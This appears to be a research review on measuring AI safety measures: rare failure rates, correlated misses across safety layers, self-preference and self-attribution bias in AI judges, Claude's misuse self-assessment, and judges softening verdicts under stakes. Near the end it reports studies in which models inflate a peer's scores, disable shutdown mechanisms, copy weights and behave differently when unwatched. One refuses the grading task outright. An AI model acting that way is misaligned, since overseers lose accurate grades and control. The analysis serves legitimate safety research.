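Estimating a measure's effect on rare failures is even harder, because it requires telling two low rates apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a developer who wants to show that a measure has halved a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 harmful requests. A clean result, with no failures on any of them, would be 77% as likely without the improvement as with it, so it would be very weak evidence that the measure worked. The test would need about 4,600 requests to make a clean result ten times as likely with the improvement as without it. If the original failure rate were 1 in 100, 458 requests would be enough. Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate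 for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

One way to estimate the rate of a rare failure is to make the failure more common, measure it, and calculate the original rate from the result. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied safety training that teaches a small model to write more secure code. In their main example, 2,000 attempts typically produced no failures before or after the training, so they could not tell whether it had helped. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand attempts.

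Their method compares the probabilities that the trained and untrained models assign to each possible next word. It reverses the change that training made and exaggerates the reversal until failures become frequent. It then uses about 1,000 graded attempts to estimate how quickly failures become rarer with less exaggeration, and extends that trend back to the real models. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured failure rate, and the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

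A factor of three is very good for such rare events, but the method needs both versions of the model and their full word probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial systems. It also estimates only how often a known failure occurs on known requests, so it can't find an attack that nobody has tried.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Instead of testing one measure for extremely rare failures, a developer might combine several ordinary ones. Suppose that refusal training, a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks. Now suppose that one attack in twenty defeats all three for the same reason, perhaps because it uses a disguise that none of them can read. Each measure still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other attacks. The share that gets past all three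 is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

An AI model that read three separate test reports and multiplied the miss rates would estimate that 0.1% of attacks get past all three measures. The true figure is 5%, which is fifty times higher. Multiplication works only if each later rate is measured on the attacks that the earlier measures missed. Here the three rates are then 10%, 53% and 95%, and their product is about 5%.

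Adding more measures with the same weakness would not help. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten measures with a 10% chance of failure each would all fail once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated. *SAGE* (2026) warns that safety measures fail together when they share training data, an underlying model, rules or infrastructure. The same problem arises in engineering. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a small common cause can account for most of the chance that two otherwise reliable barriers both fail.

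Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between two AI judges' misses on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Each judge missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. If all of this overlap came from actions that both judges miss for the same reason, those actions would make up about 4.9% of the total, close to the one in twenty in the example above.

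A judge combined with a set of fixed rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, while the rules and judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. The rules match patterns in the text and don't rely on a language model, which may be why their misses overlapped so little with the judge's. But the developers of the rules had used many of the same test cases to improve them, and no attacker was adapting to the rules or the judge. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that avoided them and then work on deceiving the judge.

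A developer can detect an error as large as the one in the three-layer example by testing the measures together. If 5% of attacks get past all three, 60 independent attacks have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If the true figure is 0.1%, the chance is 6%.

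## Do models go easier on their own work?

Models often go easier on their own work, in two ways. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. It can distort comparisons, such as when Claude grades both Claude and a rival. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A developer can trigger it by asking a model to check an action in the same conversation where it took that action. Starting a new conversation avoids self-attribution bias, but a judge may still favour the kind of answer it would have written.

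### Why a gap in scores proves nothing

Suppose a model compares its own answers with a rival's and prefers its own on 60 questions out of 100. It may be biased, or its answers may really be better on 60 questions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate these possibilities by treating a judge's score for an answer as the answer's quality plus the judge's bias. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the rival's, and let b be the judge's bias towards itself. Then:

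chance that the judge prefers its own answer = σ(δ + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. An unbiased judge would prefer the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, averages the gap between these probabilities over all questions:

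DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

In practice, this is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate an unbiased judge would give it. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimated the unbiased rate with gold judgments, which combined the verdicts of three models from other families.

In one of their comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The gold judgments favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so if anything, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Without the gold judgments, the difference between the two models would have looked like mild self-preference by Qwen. Small models judged their own answers much less accurately. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself a win rate 41.7 percentage points above the gold one, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version.

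A high DBG score can also come from poor judgement. A judge that picks at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points, even though it has no preference for itself. Qwen2.5-0.5B may be close to this case, because its rival was a model 140 times its size. DBG scores for different pairs of models are also hard to compare, because a bias of b = 0.5 raises the win rate by 12 points if the answers are equally good, but by only 2 points if δ is 3.

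The gold judgments also contain errors. On 100 comparisons between two Llama models, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time and gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from the humans. That 3-point difference is larger than the bias measured for the 14B model, so the method is better at detecting large biases than small ones. Human gold judgments would be more convincing, but they are expensive. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need them, and reports strong self-preference in several leading models that are otherwise good at telling answers apart.

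*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether apparent self-preference is really poor judgement. It compares how a judge votes on its own answer with how it votes when another model's answer takes its place. If the judge favours the other model's answer just as much, its verdict is a mistake but not self-preference. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant after this comparison, but they made up 89.6% of the total measured self-preference, so the comparison mostly removed weak cases.

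### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Models sometimes prefer their own answers because those answers are correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers could be checked. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models, seeing each pair twice with the order swapped. Models that solved more tasks also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem that only one of the two models had solved, its answer was correct 97% of the time.

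But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge and its rival disagree on 1,000 problems, and the judge is right on 960 and the rival on the other 40. If the judge prefers its own answer on all 960 and on 86% of the other 40, it prefers its own answer about 994 times and is right in 97% of those cases, but it chooses the rival's correct answer on at most 6 of the 40 problems it got wrong.

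The 86% is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know how many of a model's mistakes a self-check would catch. It could arise without favouritism, because a model that made a mistake in its reasoning may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's answer. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison is designed to detect this. Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict. That makes sense if the preference comes partly from a lack of skill, since more reasoning gives the judge another chance to solve the problem.

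### Self-preference in current models

All the models in those two 2025 papers are now old, but newer ones also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. Their main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge:

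rank bias = average position from the other seven judges − position from the answer's own model

A positive result means that a model placed its own answer closer to first than the other models did. All eight models had a positive result, averaging 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. The positions in the table that models gave themselves are calculated from the share of rivals each model ranked below its own answer.

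| Judge | Average position it gave its own answers | Average position from the other judges | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
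| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 put its own answer first almost every time, but the other judges also rated its answers highly. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case of bias, because it usually put its own answer first or second while the others put it in the middle. The Qwen models ranked their own answers near the bottom, and counting only wins would have made them look unbiased.

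The average of 1.22 slightly overstates how far each model promoted itself. A judge that moves its own answer up pushes others down, so the other judges' self-preference also lowers each answer's position. This probably accounts for about an eighth of the 1.22. The comparison with other AI judges is a more serious problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol might be right about its answers and the other seven wrong. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished the physician review that could settle this.

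The bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the same eight models judged simulated consultations with patients. Removing the grading criteria made little difference. Judges also ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. But this average includes each model's own answers, so it can't show whether a model favours a related model or the two make similar errors, as models from the same family tend to do.

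Developers who measure harm usually rely on absolute scores rather than rankings, and a model can appear to favor its own work by one measure but not the other. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers far higher than others did but scored them 0.75 points lower, which suggests that it is generally a strict grader. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a similar pattern among three AI agents that reviewed 117 papers they had written. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average. Codex was the strictest reviewer of every agent's papers and Kimi Code was the most lenient, but Kimi Code did not score its own papers highest. If a developer replaces a model's self-review with a review by a different model, the score may therefore change a lot for reasons that have little to do with self-preference.

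Models seem to prefer their own answers partly because the style is familiar. Chen, Wang and colleagues had a separate model rewrite two models' answers in the same style. The smaller model's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and the larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) went further by using a task with no writing. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then judged their own and one another's selections without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own selections. After adjustments for selection quality and judge strictness, the average preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.18 with the inclusion of two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Individual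 judges varied considerably in both directions.

Chae and colleagues suggest that most reported self-preference may be a measurement error. They cite Roytburg and colleagues as attributing almost 90% of it to judges' uncertainty, but in their abstract, Roytburg and colleagues attribute that share to the examples that passed their test. The story experiment also removed the feature that judges may be responding to, so real self-preference could still exist in ordinary text.

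Style could affect the grades when a safety measure changes which model writes the output. Suppose a filter has Claude rewrite another model's risky replies, and Claude then grades the replies with and without the filter. Some of the apparent improvement could come from Claude favoring its own style. Using a judge from another model family, or having people grade a sample from both versions, would help reveal this.

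### Rating the same action in different places

Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate because researchers can keep both the judge and the action the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) changed only where the action appeared in the conversation. In the fresh-context version, the user presented the action in the first message of a new conversation, and the model rated it. In the previous-turn version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

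The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In one experiment, the models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) for real software bugs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The programs' own tests showed which patches worked. In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that encouraged insecure programming and kept the patches in which the model had followed them. They then asked models to rate a patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. They also had models rate actions on a computer, such as opening links in phishing emails and leaking confidential documents.

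Given one broken patch and one working patch, the model ranked them wrongly on correctness about 1% of the time in a fresh context (AUROC 0.99), 8% in the previous-turn version (0.92) and 11% in the same-turn version (0.89).

The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working patches, so the two groups overlapped and no rescaling can separate them again.

Every patch in this test contained a security flaw, so every approval was an error. In one setting, a model was up to five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. If a developer relied on such a check to block insecure code, up to five times as much of it would get through.

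Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Changes this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. The model could recognise the danger, so the problem was bias rather than lack of skill, as in Claude Mythos 5's break-in during a security exercise.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that long reasoning reduced preference for wrong answers. Both results could hold, because reasoning can help a judge notice a mathematical mistake without changing how it treats an action that appears to be its own. The two papers also tested different models.

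The bias did not appear everywhere. When models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven of the ten were harsher on average if the conversation presented the essays as their own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points out of ten. The tests were simple, with short prompts and mostly single actions, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in long sessions of real work.

A fresh context doesn't guarantee an accurate review either. The AUROC of 0.99 came from tasks where good and bad patches were easy to distinguish. On harder software tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that separate agents reviewing finished work did little better than chance, even though they had no earlier conversation to bias them.

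### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Before using a monitor, a developer usually tests it on a fixed set of examples with known answers. Other models or people wrote most of these examples, so the developer can reuse them for every new monitor. Khullar and colleagues found that this kind of test can hide self-attribution bias. When the patches came from a different model, both the previous-turn and same-turn versions had an AUROC of 0.99. The bias appeared only when models rated their own patches.

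Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way, because placing another model's patch in the model's earlier message is often not enough to make the model treat it as its own. This also counts against the simpler explanation that models just find the fresh-context instructions stricter. Stricter instructions should lower the ratings of other models' patches too, but the gap often disappeared for those patches. In the tests involving phishing emails and similar situations, however, the ratings changed even though the actions had not come from the model being tested.

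When the false alarm rate must be low, a drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 can greatly reduce the share of bad patches a monitor catches. Suppose the scores of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of good patches. With an AUROC of 0.99, the monitor catches about 83% of bad patches. If self-attribution then raises the ratings of bad patches until the AUROC falls to 0.89, the monitor catches only about 28% at the same threshold. At an AUROC of 0.92, it catches about 37%.

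The developer would still believe that the monitor caught 83% of bad patches, because that was the result on the fixed examples. Using this figure to correct the monitor's count would make the estimate of bad patches too low. If 10% of the patches were bad, the monitor would flag about 3.7% of all patches, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would put the share of bad patches at about 3.3%.

To find the bias, the developer has to test the monitor on actions that the same model has just taken, in the format used in deployment. Getting enough harmful actions to test can be difficult, because a well-behaved model rarely takes them. Khullar and colleagues solved this for insecure code by planting instructions and keeping only the cases in which the model followed them. A developer can avoid much of the bias by moving the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating, though this takes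 more compute because the model has to read everything again.

### Do authorship labels matter?

Telling a model who wrote something is different from placing the text in its own earlier message. Khullar and colleagues tested explicit labels by telling a model, in a fresh context, either that it had written an insecure patch or that another model had. Each model's average risk ratings under the two labels were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The researchers conclude that explicit labels have little effect.

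Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. In their second experiment, judges scored story selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half the labels were false, and the researchers had matched selections that the judge had scored similarly without labels. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's.

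Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, 0.43 points is about 7% of the range, while the half-point that Khullar and colleagues treat as small is 5% of theirs. When Chae and colleagues repeated their own experiment on AI-written research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the range. An increase that small would not count as an effect by Khullar and colleagues' standard.

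The tasks probably explain some of the rest. A judge can find the flaw in an insecure patch by reading the code, but a story idea has no correct originality score, so a label can influence the judge more. The results within Chae and colleagues' study partly fit this explanation. The label affected originality scores for story selections more (0.53 points) than coherence scores (0.29 points). For research proposals, it raised novelty scores, slightly lowered feasibility scores, and had no clear effect on scores for expected effectiveness.

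This evidence is only suggestive, because neither study used the same models to compare labels on both kinds of task. Chae and colleagues also used newer models, and say they don't know whether the effect would appear on tasks with verifiable answers.

When Ansari and colleagues showed judges which model had written each medical answer, the average rank bias fell only from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same questions, so hiding the names would not have prevented most of the bias. A model's name also carries a reputation. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf and colleagues, 2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, even when the labels were false. Gemini gave its own work low scores under its own name and gave higher scores to text labelled as Claude's, so a judge that prefers text labelled "Claude" is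 not necessarily favouring itself.

Anthropic has tested its own models for this bias. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how models' ratings of transcripts changed when they were told that Claude had written them. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured those transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured them more, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between. The small effects of labels are reassuring, but they don't rule out self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues found that some models responded little to labels but strongly to the position of an action.

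Removing unnecessary labels does no harm and may help, especially on subjective questions. For monitoring, it is more important not to present the action as part of the model's own side of the conversation.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

The best evidence that a model can usefully monitor its own conversations comes from a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude replies to a user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

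Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These results deserve to be taken seriously because the format closely resembles the previous-turn version that Khullar and colleagues warn against. They show that a model can detect a large share of misuse without starting a new conversation.

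Anthropic has a strong financial reason to use this format. The software has already processed the conversation and stored the results in memory, so Claude can assess it without rereading it. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the assessment adds less than 2% to the computation, whereas some separate classifiers use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

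Training probably helps too. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it for accurate classifications and for priority scores close to that model's. Khullar and colleagues tested models without such training. Ability also matters. In a test of four model sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

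But self-assessment mainly detects misuse by users, such as requests for help with fraud. Self-attribution bias concerns how a model judges its own actions, such as writing an insecure patch or leaking a document. A model could be good at recognising fraudulent requests and still be too lenient about its own mistakes, so the 78% can't be used as an estimate of how much of its own misbehaviour Claude would report.

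The 78% was also measured against another AI model's judgments, so misuse that both it and Claude miss does not lower the score. Training Claude on a stronger model's assessments could make the two more likely to miss the same things. Anthropic partly tested this by leaving all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data. According to 凤凰网, Claude's detection rate in those areas barely fell, so it had learned more than a list of known violations.

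Apart from the comparison with the classifier, Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. 凤凰网 gives the example of one customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Discoveries like this show that self-assessment is a useful addition, but they can't show how much misuse it still misses.

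A false-positive rate of 1% would produce many false alarms if misuse were rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the stronger classifier is always right. In a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic reduces this problem by grouping flags by customer each night and sending accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. This makes repeated misuse easier to distinguish from false alarms spread across many customers.

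The same detector was much less effective when Anthropic tested it for blocking attacks immediately. 凤凰网 reports that it lowered the attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which messages were blocked and change their approach until one got through, which they can't do when the detector runs in the background. A developer therefore can't infer how much harm a safety measure prevents from its detection rate alone.

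Two comparisons would show whether self-attribution bias affects self-assessment. Anthropic could have Claude assess the same conversations in a fresh context and see whether it flags more of them. It could also compare conversations in which Claude refused a harmful request with those in which it helped, since flagging a request it answered exposes its own failure, while flagging one it refused reflects well on it. If Claude missed more of the requests it had answered, self-assessment would be least reliable for the failures that a developer needs to count to measure how well refusal training works.

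## Do models soften their verdicts when the result has consequences?

Developers use judges' verdicts to decide whether to release a model, retrain it or withdraw it. A judge that knows this may grade more leniently. When researchers told three older models about such consequences, the models called slightly fewer replies unsafe, though not on every kind of material. In other experiments, models inflated another AI's scores to save it from shutdown, and models that could report their own misbehaviour rarely did so and downplayed it. The causes are uncertain, but loyalty to other AIs is probably not the main one.

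### Telling the judge what depends on its verdict

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) kept the replies fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. It used 1,520 replies to questions from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test safety, and MT-Bench, which tests general quality. The replies fell into four equal groups: good answers, refusals, overtly harmful replies, and borderline replies that were misleading or subtly harmful. For example, a good answer about household chemicals warns readers never to store bleach and ammonia together. The borderline version describes the reaction between the two as general knowledge and leaves out the warning.

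Three judges labelled every reply safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, which gave 18,240 verdicts. The neutral instructions said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

Across the two safety tests, DeepSeek-R1-32B had the largest drop in the share of borderline replies it called unsafe. On HarmBench, that share fell from 33.1% under the neutral instructions to 23.3% when high scores led to deployment. The table gives this share for each judge.

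| Judge | Test | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

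A shift like the largest one would make a corrected estimate inaccurate. Suppose a developer measured the judge's sensitivity at 33.1% with neutral instructions, then graded a new model with instructions that mentioned deployment. Leaving false alarms aside, the corrected count of harmful replies would be about 30% too low. On HarmBench, mentioning the stakes led the judges to flag about 16% fewer borderline replies on average, but only about 3% fewer overtly harmful ones. A safety measure that stops overt harm but not subtle harm would therefore leave the replies on which the judge is most easily swayed.

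Calling fewer answers unsafe does not always make a model a worse judge. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10.0% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe under the neutral instructions, and 7.3% under each of the other three. It also flagged less borderline material. A higher threshold for calling something unsafe would produce both changes. Gupta and colleagues made the borderline replies deliberately ambiguous, so although the verdicts changed, the experiment can't show which were right.

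### How strong is the evidence?

The fall of 9.8 percentage points is much larger than is typical. Gupta and colleagues report that the unsafe rate fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two safety tests, depending on the judge and the instructions. Their detailed results give smaller averages, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Nearly all the effect comes from HarmBench, where the unsafe rate fell in 30 of 36 comparisons and rose in 3. On WildGuard, it fell in 16 and rose in 13.

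To show that the shift was not due to chance, Gupta and colleagues counted 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient. If each comparison were a coin toss, a count that high would occur less than once in 1,000 times. But the count includes comparisons in which the unsafe rate did not change. In the detailed results, the rate fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Without the unchanged comparisons, the result would still be very unlikely to arise by chance if the other 62 were independent.

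The comparisons aren't independent, because the retraining, shutdown and deployment results all share the same neutral baseline. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in the neutral run, all three later rates would look like falls. This could have happened with DeepSeek-R1-32B, because Gupta and colleagues ran it with a setting that makes its verdicts vary from run to run. Averaging the three conditions leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 fell, 5 rose and 2 did not change. Chance alone would produce at least 17 falls among the 22 that changed about 0.8% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because all three judges graded the same replies. The shift towards leniency is probably real on HarmBench, but the evidence is weaker than the published test suggests.

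It is also unclear whether the consequences caused the shift. The added text began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the judge's work as part of a safety programme, a safety audit or a deployment decision. No version added a sentence of similar length that didn't mention consequences. Zhang's experiment showed that rewording alone can shift verdicts considerably.

Evidence from exam grading partly answers this objection. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that swapping "strict" for "rigorous" or "fair" in a grader's instructions changed its average error by about one or two points, in no consistent direction. Arbitrary wording changes might therefore scatter the verdicts, but the HarmBench verdicts mostly moved one way. However, adding two sentences that set a harsh grading policy raised the average error on three models to between 20 and 26 points. A judge could also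 read a sentence about a safety audit as a hint about grading policy. Telling it that the audit was routine and would have no consequences would help separate the effect of such a hint from the effect of consequences.

The MT-Bench results, which the count of 72 leaves out, don't fit a simple story of leniency. DeepSeek-V3 called 73.8% of the flawed answers unsafe under the neutral instructions and 61.3% when high scores led to deployment, a larger fall than any on the safety tests. Yet all three judges became stricter towards refusals in all three conditions. Qwen2.5-72B's unsafe rate for refusals rose from 77.2% to 82.9% when low scores led to retraining or shutdown. These were refusals to answer ordinary questions, so a judge might reasonably mark them down, but a judge trying to spare the graded model would not have become harsher. (DeepSeek-R1-32B's part of this result rests on only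 about ten refusals per condition.)

All three judges are old open-weight models, and newer ones may respond differently. Models vary in how much instructions affect them. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small judges six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one. Qwen3-14B's results varied by only 0.08% across the six, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 10.2% under the lenient persona because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested recent models and found that the choice of judge shifted leniency by an average of 23.2 points, and that more detailed instructions made judges stricter. Gupta and colleagues' instructions did not define "safe" or "unsafe", which may have made their judges' verdicts easier to shift.

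### Did the judge hide its reasons?

DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for any mention of the stakes. They report finding none in any of the 4,560 verdicts it gave under the three sets of instructions that mentioned consequences. They conclude that monitoring a judge by reading its reasoning cannot reveal the bias, which they call "evaluation faking".

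That conclusion depends on a keyword search, which could easily miss a paraphrase. It is more puzzling that the search found no matches at all, since its terms included "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "shut down". In thousands of discussions of harmful requests, judges would be expected to use some of these words by chance, for instance when mentioning the consequences of following dangerous advice. The search may therefore not have processed the reasoning properly. A simple test would be to plant a few mentions of the stakes and check that the search finds them. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts.

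Even if the judge's reasoning really never mentioned the consequences, that would not show that the judge was faking anything. Models often respond to the wording of their instructions without commenting on it, and "faking" implies that the judge had reached a stricter verdict and withheld it, which nothing in the experiment shows. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge's written reasoning will reveal everything that affected its verdict.

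### Is leniency before deployment a paradox?

Gupta and colleagues expected judges to be stricter when a model might be deployed, since an unsafe model would reach millions of people. Instead, the unsafe rate fell. They called this the "deployment paradox" and suggested that high stakes of any kind trigger a habit of avoiding conflict.

But a lenient verdict helps the graded model in all three conditions, either by sparing it from retraining or shutdown or by getting it a wider release. A judge that favoured the graded model would therefore be lenient in all of them, and the result is a paradox only if the judge is mainly concerned about users. The experiment can't distinguish favouring the graded model from avoiding conflict. Adding a condition in which a high score harms the model, for example by making it the first candidate for retirement, could distinguish them. A judge that favoured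 the model should then become stricter, while one that avoided conflict by not giving bad marks should stay lenient.

Gupta and colleagues also predicted that shutdown would have a larger effect than retraining, because it is permanent, but its effect was smaller. In their detailed results for the two safety tests, the average fall was 2.2 points for retraining, 1.3 for shutdown and 1.2 for deployment. These differences are small, but they don't support the idea that judges become more lenient as the threat to the graded model grows.

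### Grading an AI that faces shutdown

A stronger effect appears when the judge is an agent that has worked with the AI it is grading. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested eight models in this position for *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Kahn (2026) explains in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that a model had to assess another AI's performance or manage the files that contained it at a fictional company. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Nobody told the model to protect the other AI, and it learned about their past cooperation from material it came across during the task.

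Some models raised the peer's scores above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and its private notes referred to getting the score over the threshold. Anyone reading the model's reasoning could have seen the effect of the stakes, unlike in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

Score inflation was one of four behaviours in the study, and the most striking figures are for the other three. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. These figures don't measure dishonest grading, so a developer can't use them to estimate how far a judge's scores are wrong. The effect may be milder for grading. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes GPT-5.2's misrepresentation as consistent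 but moderate.

Models sometimes graded a peer accurately when they believed people were watching, but inflated its scores when they believed nobody was. A developer who checked such a model only under obvious supervision would overrate its accuracy as a judge. Dietrich suggests having the model grade the same material with and without signs of monitoring and comparing the results.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. A refusal leaves the developer without an estimate, but the developer can see that it is missing, while an inflated score looks like any other score.

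### Would models protect a human colleague?

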